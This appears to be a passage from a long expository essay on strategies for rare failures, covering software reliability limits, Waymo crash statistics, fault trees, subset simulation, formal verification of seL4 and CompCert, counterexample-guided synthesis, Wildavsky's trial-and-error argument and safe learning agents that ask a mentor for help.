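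Versions written by independent teams don't necessarily fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of those and never fails on the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but here they fail together on 1 in 10,000.

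Experiments have found dependence between the failures of separately written versions of a program. In the best known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini concluded from this and similar work that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than if they failed independently.

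A test of reasonable length also cannot show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who ran the system for a century would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate that joint failures are hundreds of times rarer than they are.

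### What the engineers believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same limit through Bayesian statistics, in which evidence changes an observer's earlier beliefs. For an observer who begins with a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, they calculated that after t₀ clean hours the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should assign a 50% chance to another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a 0.1% chance to another million. She would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to assign a 50% chance to another billion.

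Aircraft engineers know who wrote the software and how earlier products turned out, but Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record adds less confidence than one might expect. An observer with no prior knowledge of a development method who sees it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

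This argument leaves open how reliable the software is. As an example of very reliable products, Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were mostly by using them, which is a poor way to learn about a system whose first failure could kill everyone on board.

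Some engineers conclude from these results that probabilities have no place in software safety, and want certifiers to insist on good practice instead. Others use the results to defend existing rules, under which certifiers set a very low failure rate and then accept evidence that can't demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They argued that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is claiming that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability.

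They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set no limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. A protection system with a few lines of code is a much easier case than an air traffic network. But requirements had also been rising. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a protection system that would fail at most once in 10 million demands, and a later proposed reactor needed one that would fail at most once in a billion.

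### The driverless-car calculation

Driverless cars have an easier target, because many people would accept a car that kills less often than human drivers do. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how many miles it would take to show this. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

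without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. At that speed the human rate is about 270 deaths in a billion hours, which shows how much stricter the aviation target is.

Measuring a death rate takes longer than putting a bound on it. If testers observe x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. To reduce the margin to 20%, they need (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars, and safer cars would need even more miles.

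In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year estimate "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a developer with 100,000 cars on the road has already released them, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before release.

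A decade later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has nearly reached the smaller figure of 275 million miles by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. However, *Data*, a news article about Waymo's Phoenix service, cites federal data that include a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Nothing in the article suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but the death still counts in a comparison with the human death rate, which also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the claim that 275 million miles without a death would have supported.

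Clubic reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Less severe crashes are more common, so they are easier to measure. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than its benchmark for human drivers on similar streets, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could hardly explain a gap that large, since 3 crashes are consistent with a long-run average of at most about 8 over the same distance.

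The company chose the benchmark, so independent work matters here. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts the number of Waymo's driverless crashes at 64.

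There is now strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people on the streets they use. Jacobs notes, though, that the cars in the study stayed off highways and drove more often on slow streets, and that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that combined safety figures can understate unusual cases. A mistake in a rare situation barely changes an average over 271 million miles. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, and millions of miles on city streets would have provided little evidence about that problem.

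Lorenzo Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, pointed out that the RAND calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Developers keep changing the software, so miles driven on an old version are only partial evidence about a new one. Strigini still thought the calculation was useful, because a claim that fails even when every mile is counted in full is certainly too optimistic.

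### Working through the parts

When a failure is too rare for testing to rule out, engineers analyze the design. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a procedure in 1949, they list the ways each part of a system could fail, trace the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, and decide which failures need a change in the design.

A chemical reactor's emergency cooling system might have a temperature sensor, a valve and two pumps, only one of which has to work. The sensor could read too high, read too low or stick at one value. If it reads too high, the cooling starts unnecessarily and the plant loses a day's production. If it reads too low, the cooling may not start. The analysis shows the difference between these failures, which a general test of whether the sensor works could miss.

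Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. This can wrongly rank a moderate failure above a catastrophic one. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate one that is more frequent and harder to detect scores 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. Someone trying to exclude catastrophes should look at the severity score first, regardless of the product.

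The method works well for a single broken part. Because the engineers usually consider one failure at a time, they can easily miss a harmful combination of two. They can also miss accidents in which every part works as intended but the intended behavior was wrong. And they can only list the failures someone on the team thinks of.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Analysts start with the event they want to exclude, such as "the reactor gets no emergency cooling", and ask what could cause it directly. They join the causes with OR if any one is enough, and with AND if all must happen together. Then they do the same for each cause until they reach events whose probability they can estimate.

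For the reactor, leaving the sensor aside, the cooling fails if the valve sticks OR if pump A fails AND pump B fails. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that bring about the top event. One contains the valve alone and the other contains both pumps. Suppose the valve sticks once in 100,000 demands and each pump fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that the cooling fails is about

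0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011.

The valve accounts for about 90% of this, so a third pump would be almost useless and a second valve would help a great deal.

This calculation depends on independence as much as the one for separately written programs. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flood or the same mistake by one mechanic. Shared causes then add 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, and the total rises to about 0.00006, more than five times the first answer. Engineers can include shared causes in the tree if they know of them. If they leave one out, the calculated probability will be too low, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar criticism of software reliability models. Analysts often derive such a model from the design itself, so it repeats the designer's omissions.

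### Reaching one in a million in six steps

Sometimes engineers have a good computer model of a system, but the failure is too rare to appear when they run it. Suppose a tower's greatest sway in a year is normally distributed with mean 20 cm and standard deviation 10 cm, and the tower collapses if it sways more than 67.5 cm. The chance of collapse in a given year is then about one in a million. An engineer who has the simulation but doesn't know this distribution could simulate 100 million years of storms and expect about 100 collapses, which would be enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%.

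Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, needs far fewer runs. It treats the collapse as the last of a series of nested events, each of which is fairly common once the one before it has happened. If F₁ contains F₂, which contains F₃, and so on up to the collapse F₆, then

P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅).

If each of the six factors is one in ten, the product is one in a million.

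The engineer first simulates 1,000 storms at random and picks out the 100 that make the tower sway most, in this example by more than about 33 cm. She makes small random changes to each of these, rejecting any change that brings the sway back below 33 cm. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the storms in their natural proportions. She generates nine new storms from each starting storm, which brings the total back to 1,000, all with sways above 33 cm. The worst 100 of these produce sways above about 43 cm and become the next starting points. Further rounds raise the level to about 51, 57 and 63 cm, and about a tenth of the storms in the last round produce sways above 67.5 cm.

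The first round takes 1,000 runs and each of the other five takes 900, so she needs 5,500 runs instead of 100 million. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because her answer is also less precise. Even if all the storms were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain simulation could match that with about 19 million runs. In practice the error is larger, because storms that descend from the same starting point resemble one another. The method still needs hundreds or thousands of times fewer runs than plain simulation for the same precision.

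This method works only if milder cases lead towards the failure. Suppose the tower also collapses in a gentle wind of one particular speed, because the gusts match its natural frequency, but sways very little at nearby speeds. The first 1,000 storms will probably not include that speed, and the engineer then simulates stronger and stronger winds in the remaining rounds. Her estimate leaves out the second kind of collapse, and its margin of error does not account for the omission.

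Software often fails in this abrupt way. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers can gain a margin of safety by building a bridge for heavier loads than it will ever carry, but that a program may work on one input and fail on the next, with no measure comparable to the strain on a bridge. If every input either passes or fails, the engineer has nothing to rank in the first round, and subset simulation is no better than trying inputs at random.

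The estimated probability also depends on the storms she feeds into the model. If extreme storms are more common than she assumed, the tower's chance of failing could be much higher than one in a million, however many times she runs the model.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, so it doesn't need a distribution of storms or inputs. Consider a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step. To show that it never reaches an odd number, we check that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. These two checks cover every step, however long the counter runs.

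Proofs about software use the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. Engineers write down exactly what the program should do, then prove that the code can't do anything else. Software called a proof assistant checks each step. The system has to be simple enough to verify, and Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design for it from the start.

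In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems yet existed. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof for a strong candidate, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. An error in it can undermine every program that runs on it.

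seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of its behaviour and a more detailed one, and proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows and that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows. It follows that the code can't crash or write outside its own memory, as long as the assumptions hold. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. Along the way the team found 144 defects in the C code, although people had already been testing and using the kernel.

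The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the code that starts the machine were all correct. Researchers later removed some of these assumptions. For one type of processor, for example, they proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler being correct. But the kernel still runs on physical chips. Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks disclosed in 2018, read secret data by measuring small differences in processor timing. The seL4 proofs don't model timing at that level of detail, so they can't exclude such attacks.

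A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in the compiler can make a correct program run incorrectly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah then ran an unusually thorough search for errors in CompCert and other compilers. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, and they published their findings in 2011.

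Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but in parts the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and which Leroy's team had not yet verified. Another arose because the team's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of one number in an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that was correct according to the description but impossible on the real chip. Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which were verified. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing the version then in development without finding a case where it produced wrong code.

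This is about as good as evidence for a proof gets, because the people looking for errors had not written the proof. Such evidence is also rare, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much a new proof should raise anyone's confidence. Csmith also can't expose an error that appears only in the kinds of program it never generates.

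### Failures outside the model

Fault trees, subset simulation and proofs all give answers about a model of the system, and the model may be wrong. Let A be the event that an analysis is sound in every way that matters. The probability of failure is then

P(failure) = P(failure given A) × P(A) + P(failure given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an analysis gives a system a one in a billion probability of failure, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the system fails with probability 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in 10 million to the probability of failure, a hundred times the calculated figure. If the engineers improved the design until the analysis gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. They would do better to look for mistakes in the analysis, although they can only guess at the 1 in 1,000 chance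 that it contains one.

Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that they would give this kind of doubt much more weight if they were rewriting their paper. They also suggested that proofs and careful development are better evidence that a program has no faults than that its failure rate is below a particular number. An engineer could then estimate the chance that the program has no faults separately from any failure rate.

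The American nuclear test Castle Bravo shows what can happen when a model leaves something out. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, scientists from Los Alamos exploded a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons, though they had expected about 6.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron strikes it. Tritium fuses readily and releases a lot of energy. More than half of the lithium was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute almost nothing. But the explosion produced very energetic neutrons that split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium increased the fusion, and the additional neutrons from fusion split more of the uranium around the fuel.

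Fallout reached inhabited atolls, where the islanders received large doses of radiation before the authorities evacuated them. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru*, whose radio operator died that September. The designers could have repeated their calculation a million times with slightly different inputs and still got an answer near 6 megatons, because it left out the reaction between lithium-7 and fast neutrons. To find the mistake beforehand, somebody would have had to question the assumption about lithium-7 and measure that reaction.

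## Which features of a problem decide between the strategies?

The choice of strategy depends largely on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recover from it. The chemists lose the price of one test when a compound is useless, but nobody could undo the fallout from Castle Bravo. The choice also depends on whether researchers can check a success, how often people will use the result, and whether somebody is looking for a case where it fails.

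| Feature | Favours a search | Favours exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed trial | Small compared with the prize | Large compared with the prize |
| Reversibility | Researchers can repair the damage and try again | The damage is permanent |
| Checking a success | A test can confirm it before anyone relies on it | Only long use would confirm it |
| Number of uses | Few | Many |
| Source of the conditions | Chance | An adversary or optimiser that seeks out the weak case |

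The cost of a failure doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A rocket that explodes over an empty test range may cost its maker $100 million, but the company can build another. Releasing a few insects of a foreign species costs almost nothing, but if they breed and spread, removing them may be impossible. The rocket company can therefore risk explosions and learn from them, while anyone planning to release the insects should first find out what the insects would do.

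A long search for rare successes is more attractive when results can be checked quickly and reliably. Mathematicians may take years to find a proof, but a computer can check it in minutes, so they can try any number of bad ideas without harm. If the check were unreliable, many apparent successes would be false. Nobody can wait 10,000 years to see whether a nuclear waste store leaks, so its designers have to work out beforehand how it could leak.

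A program that gives a wrong answer once in a million runs is good enough for a scientist who will run it 100 times, but a bank that runs it a billion times a year will get about 1,000 wrong answers.

A rare failure is more likely to be found when an adversary searches for it. Suppose that one input in 10 million makes a program reveal a password. If ordinary users enter 100,000 inputs, there is a 1% chance that at least one triggers the fault. An attacker with her own copy can try 10 million inputs, which gives her a 63% chance of finding one that works, and she can then use it against every other copy. An optimiser can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Software that picks the lightest bracket that meets a minimum strength from a million simulated ones will tend to pick one whose strength the simulation overestimates.

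Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, collected more than 110 ways of handling risk from fields as different as counter-terrorism and electrical engineering. He advises starting by asking how damaging a failure would be, what resources are available, and whether adversaries pose a real threat. The first and third questions match two features in the table. His collection includes methods for both strategies, such as multiple layers of defence for excluding rare failures and "unicorn hunting" for finding rare successes. Unicorn hunting means choosing bets that usually return little but occasionally return a great deal.

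### The price of a small chance of disaster

The features often point in different directions, and then a calculation helps. Suppose that each trial costs 0.1 and has a 1% chance of a success worth 100. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs 10,000. Write p for the chance of success, G for the gain, c for the cost of a trial, h for the hazard (the chance of an accident) and L for the loss. The expected value of a trial is

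v = pG − c − hL = 0.01 × 100 − 0.1 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = −0.1.

This search loses money on average, but a research director who judged it by experience would probably think it was profitable. She has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without an accident, and her average profit is then about 900.

If engineers cut the hazard tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, each trial is worth +0.8. If their work costs 40, it is worth paying for when more than 50 trials will follow, because 50 × 0.8 = 40. If fewer than 50 will follow, the director should pay for neither the work nor the trials.

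The same money could instead go toward better searching. Doubling the chance of success to 2% would make a trial worth +0.9 even at the original hazard. Once the engineers have cut the hazard tenfold, a second tenfold cut adds only 0.09 per trial, so at the same price of 40 it needs more than 444 trials to pay for itself. Doubling the chance of success would still add 1 per trial.

The engineers would have trouble showing that they had reached an accident rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 trials without an accident, so in practice they would have to rely on analyzing how accidents happen.

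### When an accident ends the search

So far the director has paid for each accident and carried on. Suppose now that an accident also ends the search for good. If she plans N trials, the number she can expect to run is

(1 − (1 − h)^N) / h,

and the value of the whole search is that number times v. For 50 trials at the lower hazard the formula gives 49.99, so the break-even point hardly moves. For a plan of 100,000 trials, the difference is large.

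| Hazard per trial | Value of a trial | Value of the plan if the search can resume | Value of the plan if an accident ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 | 0 (not worth starting) | 0 (not worth starting) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 | 50,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 89,000 | 84,700 |

The second tenfold cut is worth 9,000 if the search can resume after an accident, and about 34,100 if it can't. When an accident ends the search, the director also loses every trial that would have followed. At the start of the plan, with the hazard at 1 in 100,000, those later trials are worth about 50,600, or five times the direct loss. A researcher with a long and valuable programme ahead of her should therefore spend much more on preventing this kind of accident than its immediate damage alone would justify.

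Whether the search can survive an accident also affects when to do the exclusion work. A director who can recover from accidents may start searching and make the trials safer as she goes. If an accident would end the search, she has more reason to do the exclusion work first, because the accident could happen on the first trial.

### One design for every condition

Engineers often need a single design that works under every condition, and nobody has given them the design. They have to search among designs and exclude failures among conditions. If W(c, x) means "design c works under condition x", they hope to establish that

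∃c ∀x W(c, x), or in words: some design works under every condition.

The order matters because "for every condition there is a design that works" is a much weaker claim, which allows a different design for each condition. *Theory*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on automated reasoning, gives an example in which a solver (a program that finds values satisfying given constraints) looks for a number c such that c × x = x + x. The solver returns c = 0 and x = 0, which satisfies the equation. But the task was to find one c that works for every x, and the only such c is 2.

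In *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), a programmer writes most of a program and leaves blanks for the computer to fill in. Solar-Lezama describes this as a game between an "angelic" player, who fills the blanks to keep the program from failing, and a "demonic" adversary, who chooses inputs to make it fail. The computer must fill the blanks so that the program works on every input the adversary could choose. Even simple problems can have 2^32 (about 4 billion) possible inputs, and some have more than 2^300 possible programs, so trying every program on every input is infeasible.

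Counterexample-guided search avoids most of this work. A proposer puts forward a design that works under every condition on a short list. An attacker then looks beyond the list for a counterexample, which is a condition under which the design fails. If the attacker finds one, the proposer adds it to the list and tries again. The search succeeds when the attacker shows that no counterexample exists, and fails when no available design works under every condition on the list.

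The University of Washington notes illustrate this loop with a program that should return −1 for negative whole numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive ones. Its form is "if x is less than __, return __; if x is greater than __, return __; otherwise return __". Each of the five blanks can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3^5, or 243, candidate programs.

| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample | Candidates that handle every counterexample so far |
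|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always returns 0 | 5 | 81 |
| 2 | Returns 1 for positive numbers, otherwise 0 | −3 | 27 |
| 3 | Returns the correct sign | None | 27 |

Of the 243 candidates, 27 handle both counterexamples, and 26 of those 27 get −1, 0 or 1 wrong, so the notes are mistaken in saying that the two counterexamples were enough to identify the right program. The third proposal happened to be right, but with worse luck the search could have needed up to three more counterexamples. The attacker's last check established that the program was correct, because it covered every input.

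The loop usually works because a few difficult cases rule out nearly all the wrong designs. Solar-Lezama calls this an empirical hypothesis and found that it held for most of the programs he tried. In one test, the computer had to fill in more than 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each for a version of the AES encryption cipher. It found a correct solution after examining 600 of at least 2^32,768 candidates. But his attacker checks inputs only up to a stated size, so it could miss a failure on a larger input.

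Each counterexample rules out at least the design it defeated, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) points out. The loop must therefore end if the number of designs is finite. It can still take far too long if each counterexample rules out only a few designs, as MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* shows with the task of assembling a program from ready-made components. A combination lock is an extreme case, because each wrong code rules out only itself. Jha and Seshia (2015) explain in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that the loop may never end if there are infinitely many designs. They also relate the number of counterexamples to the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the right program. For the sign program, a teacher would need three (−1, 0 and 1), although a lucky proposal can end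 the search sooner, as it did here.

The same loop can help show that a physical system is stable. An engineer can prove that a control system will never let a machine drift far from its resting position by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves rather like energy. V must be positive in every state except the resting one, and it must never increase as the machine moves. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) describes software in which the proposer suggests a formula for V after looking at only a few recorded states, and the attacker searches a whole continuous region for a state that breaks either rule. In one version the proposer used fast arithmetic with rounding errors, which couldn't lead to a false proof because the attacker checked each formula exactly. The software handled systems with up to ten variables,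 although the loop isn't guaranteed to finish. The proof is about the equations used to model the machine, so it applies to the machine only as far as those equations are accurate.

People can also run the loop by hand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a method and then looks for a plausible story in which it fails.

### Cheap tests first

The order of testing can matter more than the quality of the designs. Suppose that a design must first pass a nominal test, which covers only ordinary conditions, and then survive tests under 1,000 harsher conditions. Each of these 1,001 tests takes one unit of work. One percent of designs pass the nominal test, and each of those has a 99.9% chance of surviving any one harsher condition. Its chance of surviving all 1,000 is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so about 1 design in 272 passes every test.

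If the engineers put every design through the full sweep of 1,000 conditions, they will spend about 272 × 1,000, or 272,000, before they find one that works. If they run the nominal test first, they still examine 272 designs on average, but only 2.72 of them go on to the full sweep. The expected cost falls to

272 × 1 + 2.72 × 1,000 ≈ 3,000.

Stopping each sweep at the first failure reduces the expected number of tests to about 2,000. Recording the failures may reduce it further. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 conditions ever cause a design that has passed the nominal test to fail. Once the engineers know which ones, they can test those first, and the expected number of tests falls to about 1,300. If they also use the recorded failures to propose better designs, as counterexample-guided search does, they may need to examine fewer than 272 designs.

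A team can't skip the full sweep of the winning design, which takes 1,000 tests, unless it has a proof that covers the same conditions. If it stopped after the nominal test, it would need about 100 tests to find its first apparent success, but 63% of such designs would fail under at least one condition.

### Can people learn safety without making errors?

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was a well-known critic of exclusion. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against error. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* (Wildavsky, 1979).

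Wildavsky argued that the first models of a technology are rarely reliable, and that people make it safer by correcting the faults they find in use. With fewer trials, people find fewer faults, so more remain. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because investigators have to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The money and effort spent on this proof could have helped people cope with the dangers the investigators missed.

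Aaron Wildavsky called the attempt to prevent harm in advance "anticipation", and the ability to recover from harm "resilience". According to *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, anticipation works only if people know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience relies instead on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, which are useful whatever goes wrong.

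Castle Bravo partly supports Wildavsky, who wrote that if experience is too dangerous, people can rely only on theory. The bomb's designers learned from the explosion that their theory was incomplete, but the explosion also harmed the islanders and the fishing crew. The designers could have learned the same thing from a small experiment without harming anyone.

He was also right that refusing a trial has a downside. Suppose each trial in the model above also spares people 0.2 of harm from an older hazard. The original trial, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, is then worth +0.1 instead of −0.1, and anyone who counts only the dangers of the new method will wrongly reject it.

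Wildavsky accepted some anticipation. In his letter he proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occurred. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience is usually better. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, which reviews the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky's examples make a strong case for resilience except where people can both predict a change and know what to do about it.

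The usual reply is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it, and Wildavsky's own reasoning depends on this. As Short explains, Wildavsky held that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and some fail. When one restaurant goes bankrupt, for example, others may learn from it, and the town still has places to eat. The principle doesn't help when the failure of one part destroys the whole system. Short also criticised Wildavsky's inference that new technology must bring more safety than danger because society has kept getting safer. He noted that scientists discovered many hazards through study and careful monitoring, and that government efforts to prevent harm probably helped. The safety record is also biased, because a society that still exists has made no fatal errors.

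Wildavsky proposed dealing with large dangers by sampling the unknown in small doses. That works if a small dose reveals what a large one would do. Short worried that damage to the biosphere might build up to a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. If there is such a threshold, trials that stay below it may look harmless and reveal nothing about where it is.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state the reply mathematically. They study a computer program, or agent, that learns as it acts repeatedly in unfamiliar situations. Most methods for such agents amount to trying every kind of behaviour and seeing what works. The usual measure of success is average regret, which is how much worse the agent does per round, on average, than a good reference policy. An agent can score well on this measure and still be extremely dangerous.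 If it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake has a 10% chance of causing an irreparable catastrophe, the average added risk is only 0.1% per round, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 100 mistakes is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the agent's chances instead of averaging them. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before, the chance of surviving T rounds is

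μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that can learn only by trying things cannot make this product reliably high, since any untried action could be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It also points out that some earlier definitions of success compare an agent only with the best it could still do after its past errors. Oddly, an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful by that standard, because its later actions make no difference.

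Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor whom it can ask for help, as a self-driving car might hand control to a human driver. They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the agent can ask this rarely and its total chance of avoiding catastrophe still approaches the mentor's.

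This shows that an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe without causing one, which Wildavsky's slogan seems to rule out. But someone must already know the safe action, and human mentors usually learned it from earlier errors, their own or other people's. A new technology may have no such mentor. The choice of strategy then depends on whether early errors will be survivable and will reveal the later dangers. AI safety researchers disagree about this when they debate whether advanced AI must work on the first critical try.

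### Technology as exploration with fatal options

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Each new technology therefore carries some chance of a large reward and some chance of a fatal result. A civilisation would give up most of what it could achieve if it never explored, but would eventually draw a black ball, if the urn contains one, if it explored without any caution.

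How far to explore depends on how the rewards grow. Suppose that a civilisation values its future at V, and that each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal and otherwise adds 1 to V. Another draw raises the expected value only if

0.999 × (V + 1) > V,

which holds as long as V is below 999. A civilisation with little to lose should keep drawing, and a richer one should stop.

If each draw instead multiplies V by 1.01, another draw always raises the expected value, because 0.999 × 1.01 is more than 1. But the chance of surviving 10,000 draws is only about 1 in 22,000. The expected value still rises because it gives more weight to a tiny chance of an enormous future than to near-certain ruin. People who reject that tradeoff will want to limit the chance of ruin directly, whatever the expected value.

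Nobody knows the real share of black balls, so these calculations can't determine when to stop. The absence of a fatal draw so far is arguably weaker evidence of safety than a clean run on a test rig, because nobody would have survived to record a fatal draw.

Inventors can partly judge how dangerous an invention might be before they make it. A new bicycle gear almost certainly won't end civilisation, but a method for making pathogens more contagious might. So they can search freely among bicycle gears, and try to rule out a catastrophe before anyone carries out the first experiment with the pathogen.

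## How does the choice decide which projects are pursued?

Most researchers need funding before they can start, so how a funder chooses among proposals often determines which strategy researchers follow. Typically, several reviewers score each proposal and the funder combines the scores. Suppose three reviewers score five proposals from 1 to 10, and the funder can afford to support two.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
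|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 8, 8, 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 10, 4, 2 | 5.3 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 9, 7, 3 | 6.3 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 7, 4, 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 7 |

A funder who ranks the proposals by mean score pays for B and D. A funder who ranks them by lowest score pays for A and B, and one who ranks them by highest score pays for C and D. Proposal A, which every reviewer finds acceptable and none finds exciting, ranks first by lowest score and last by highest, while C ranks the opposite way.

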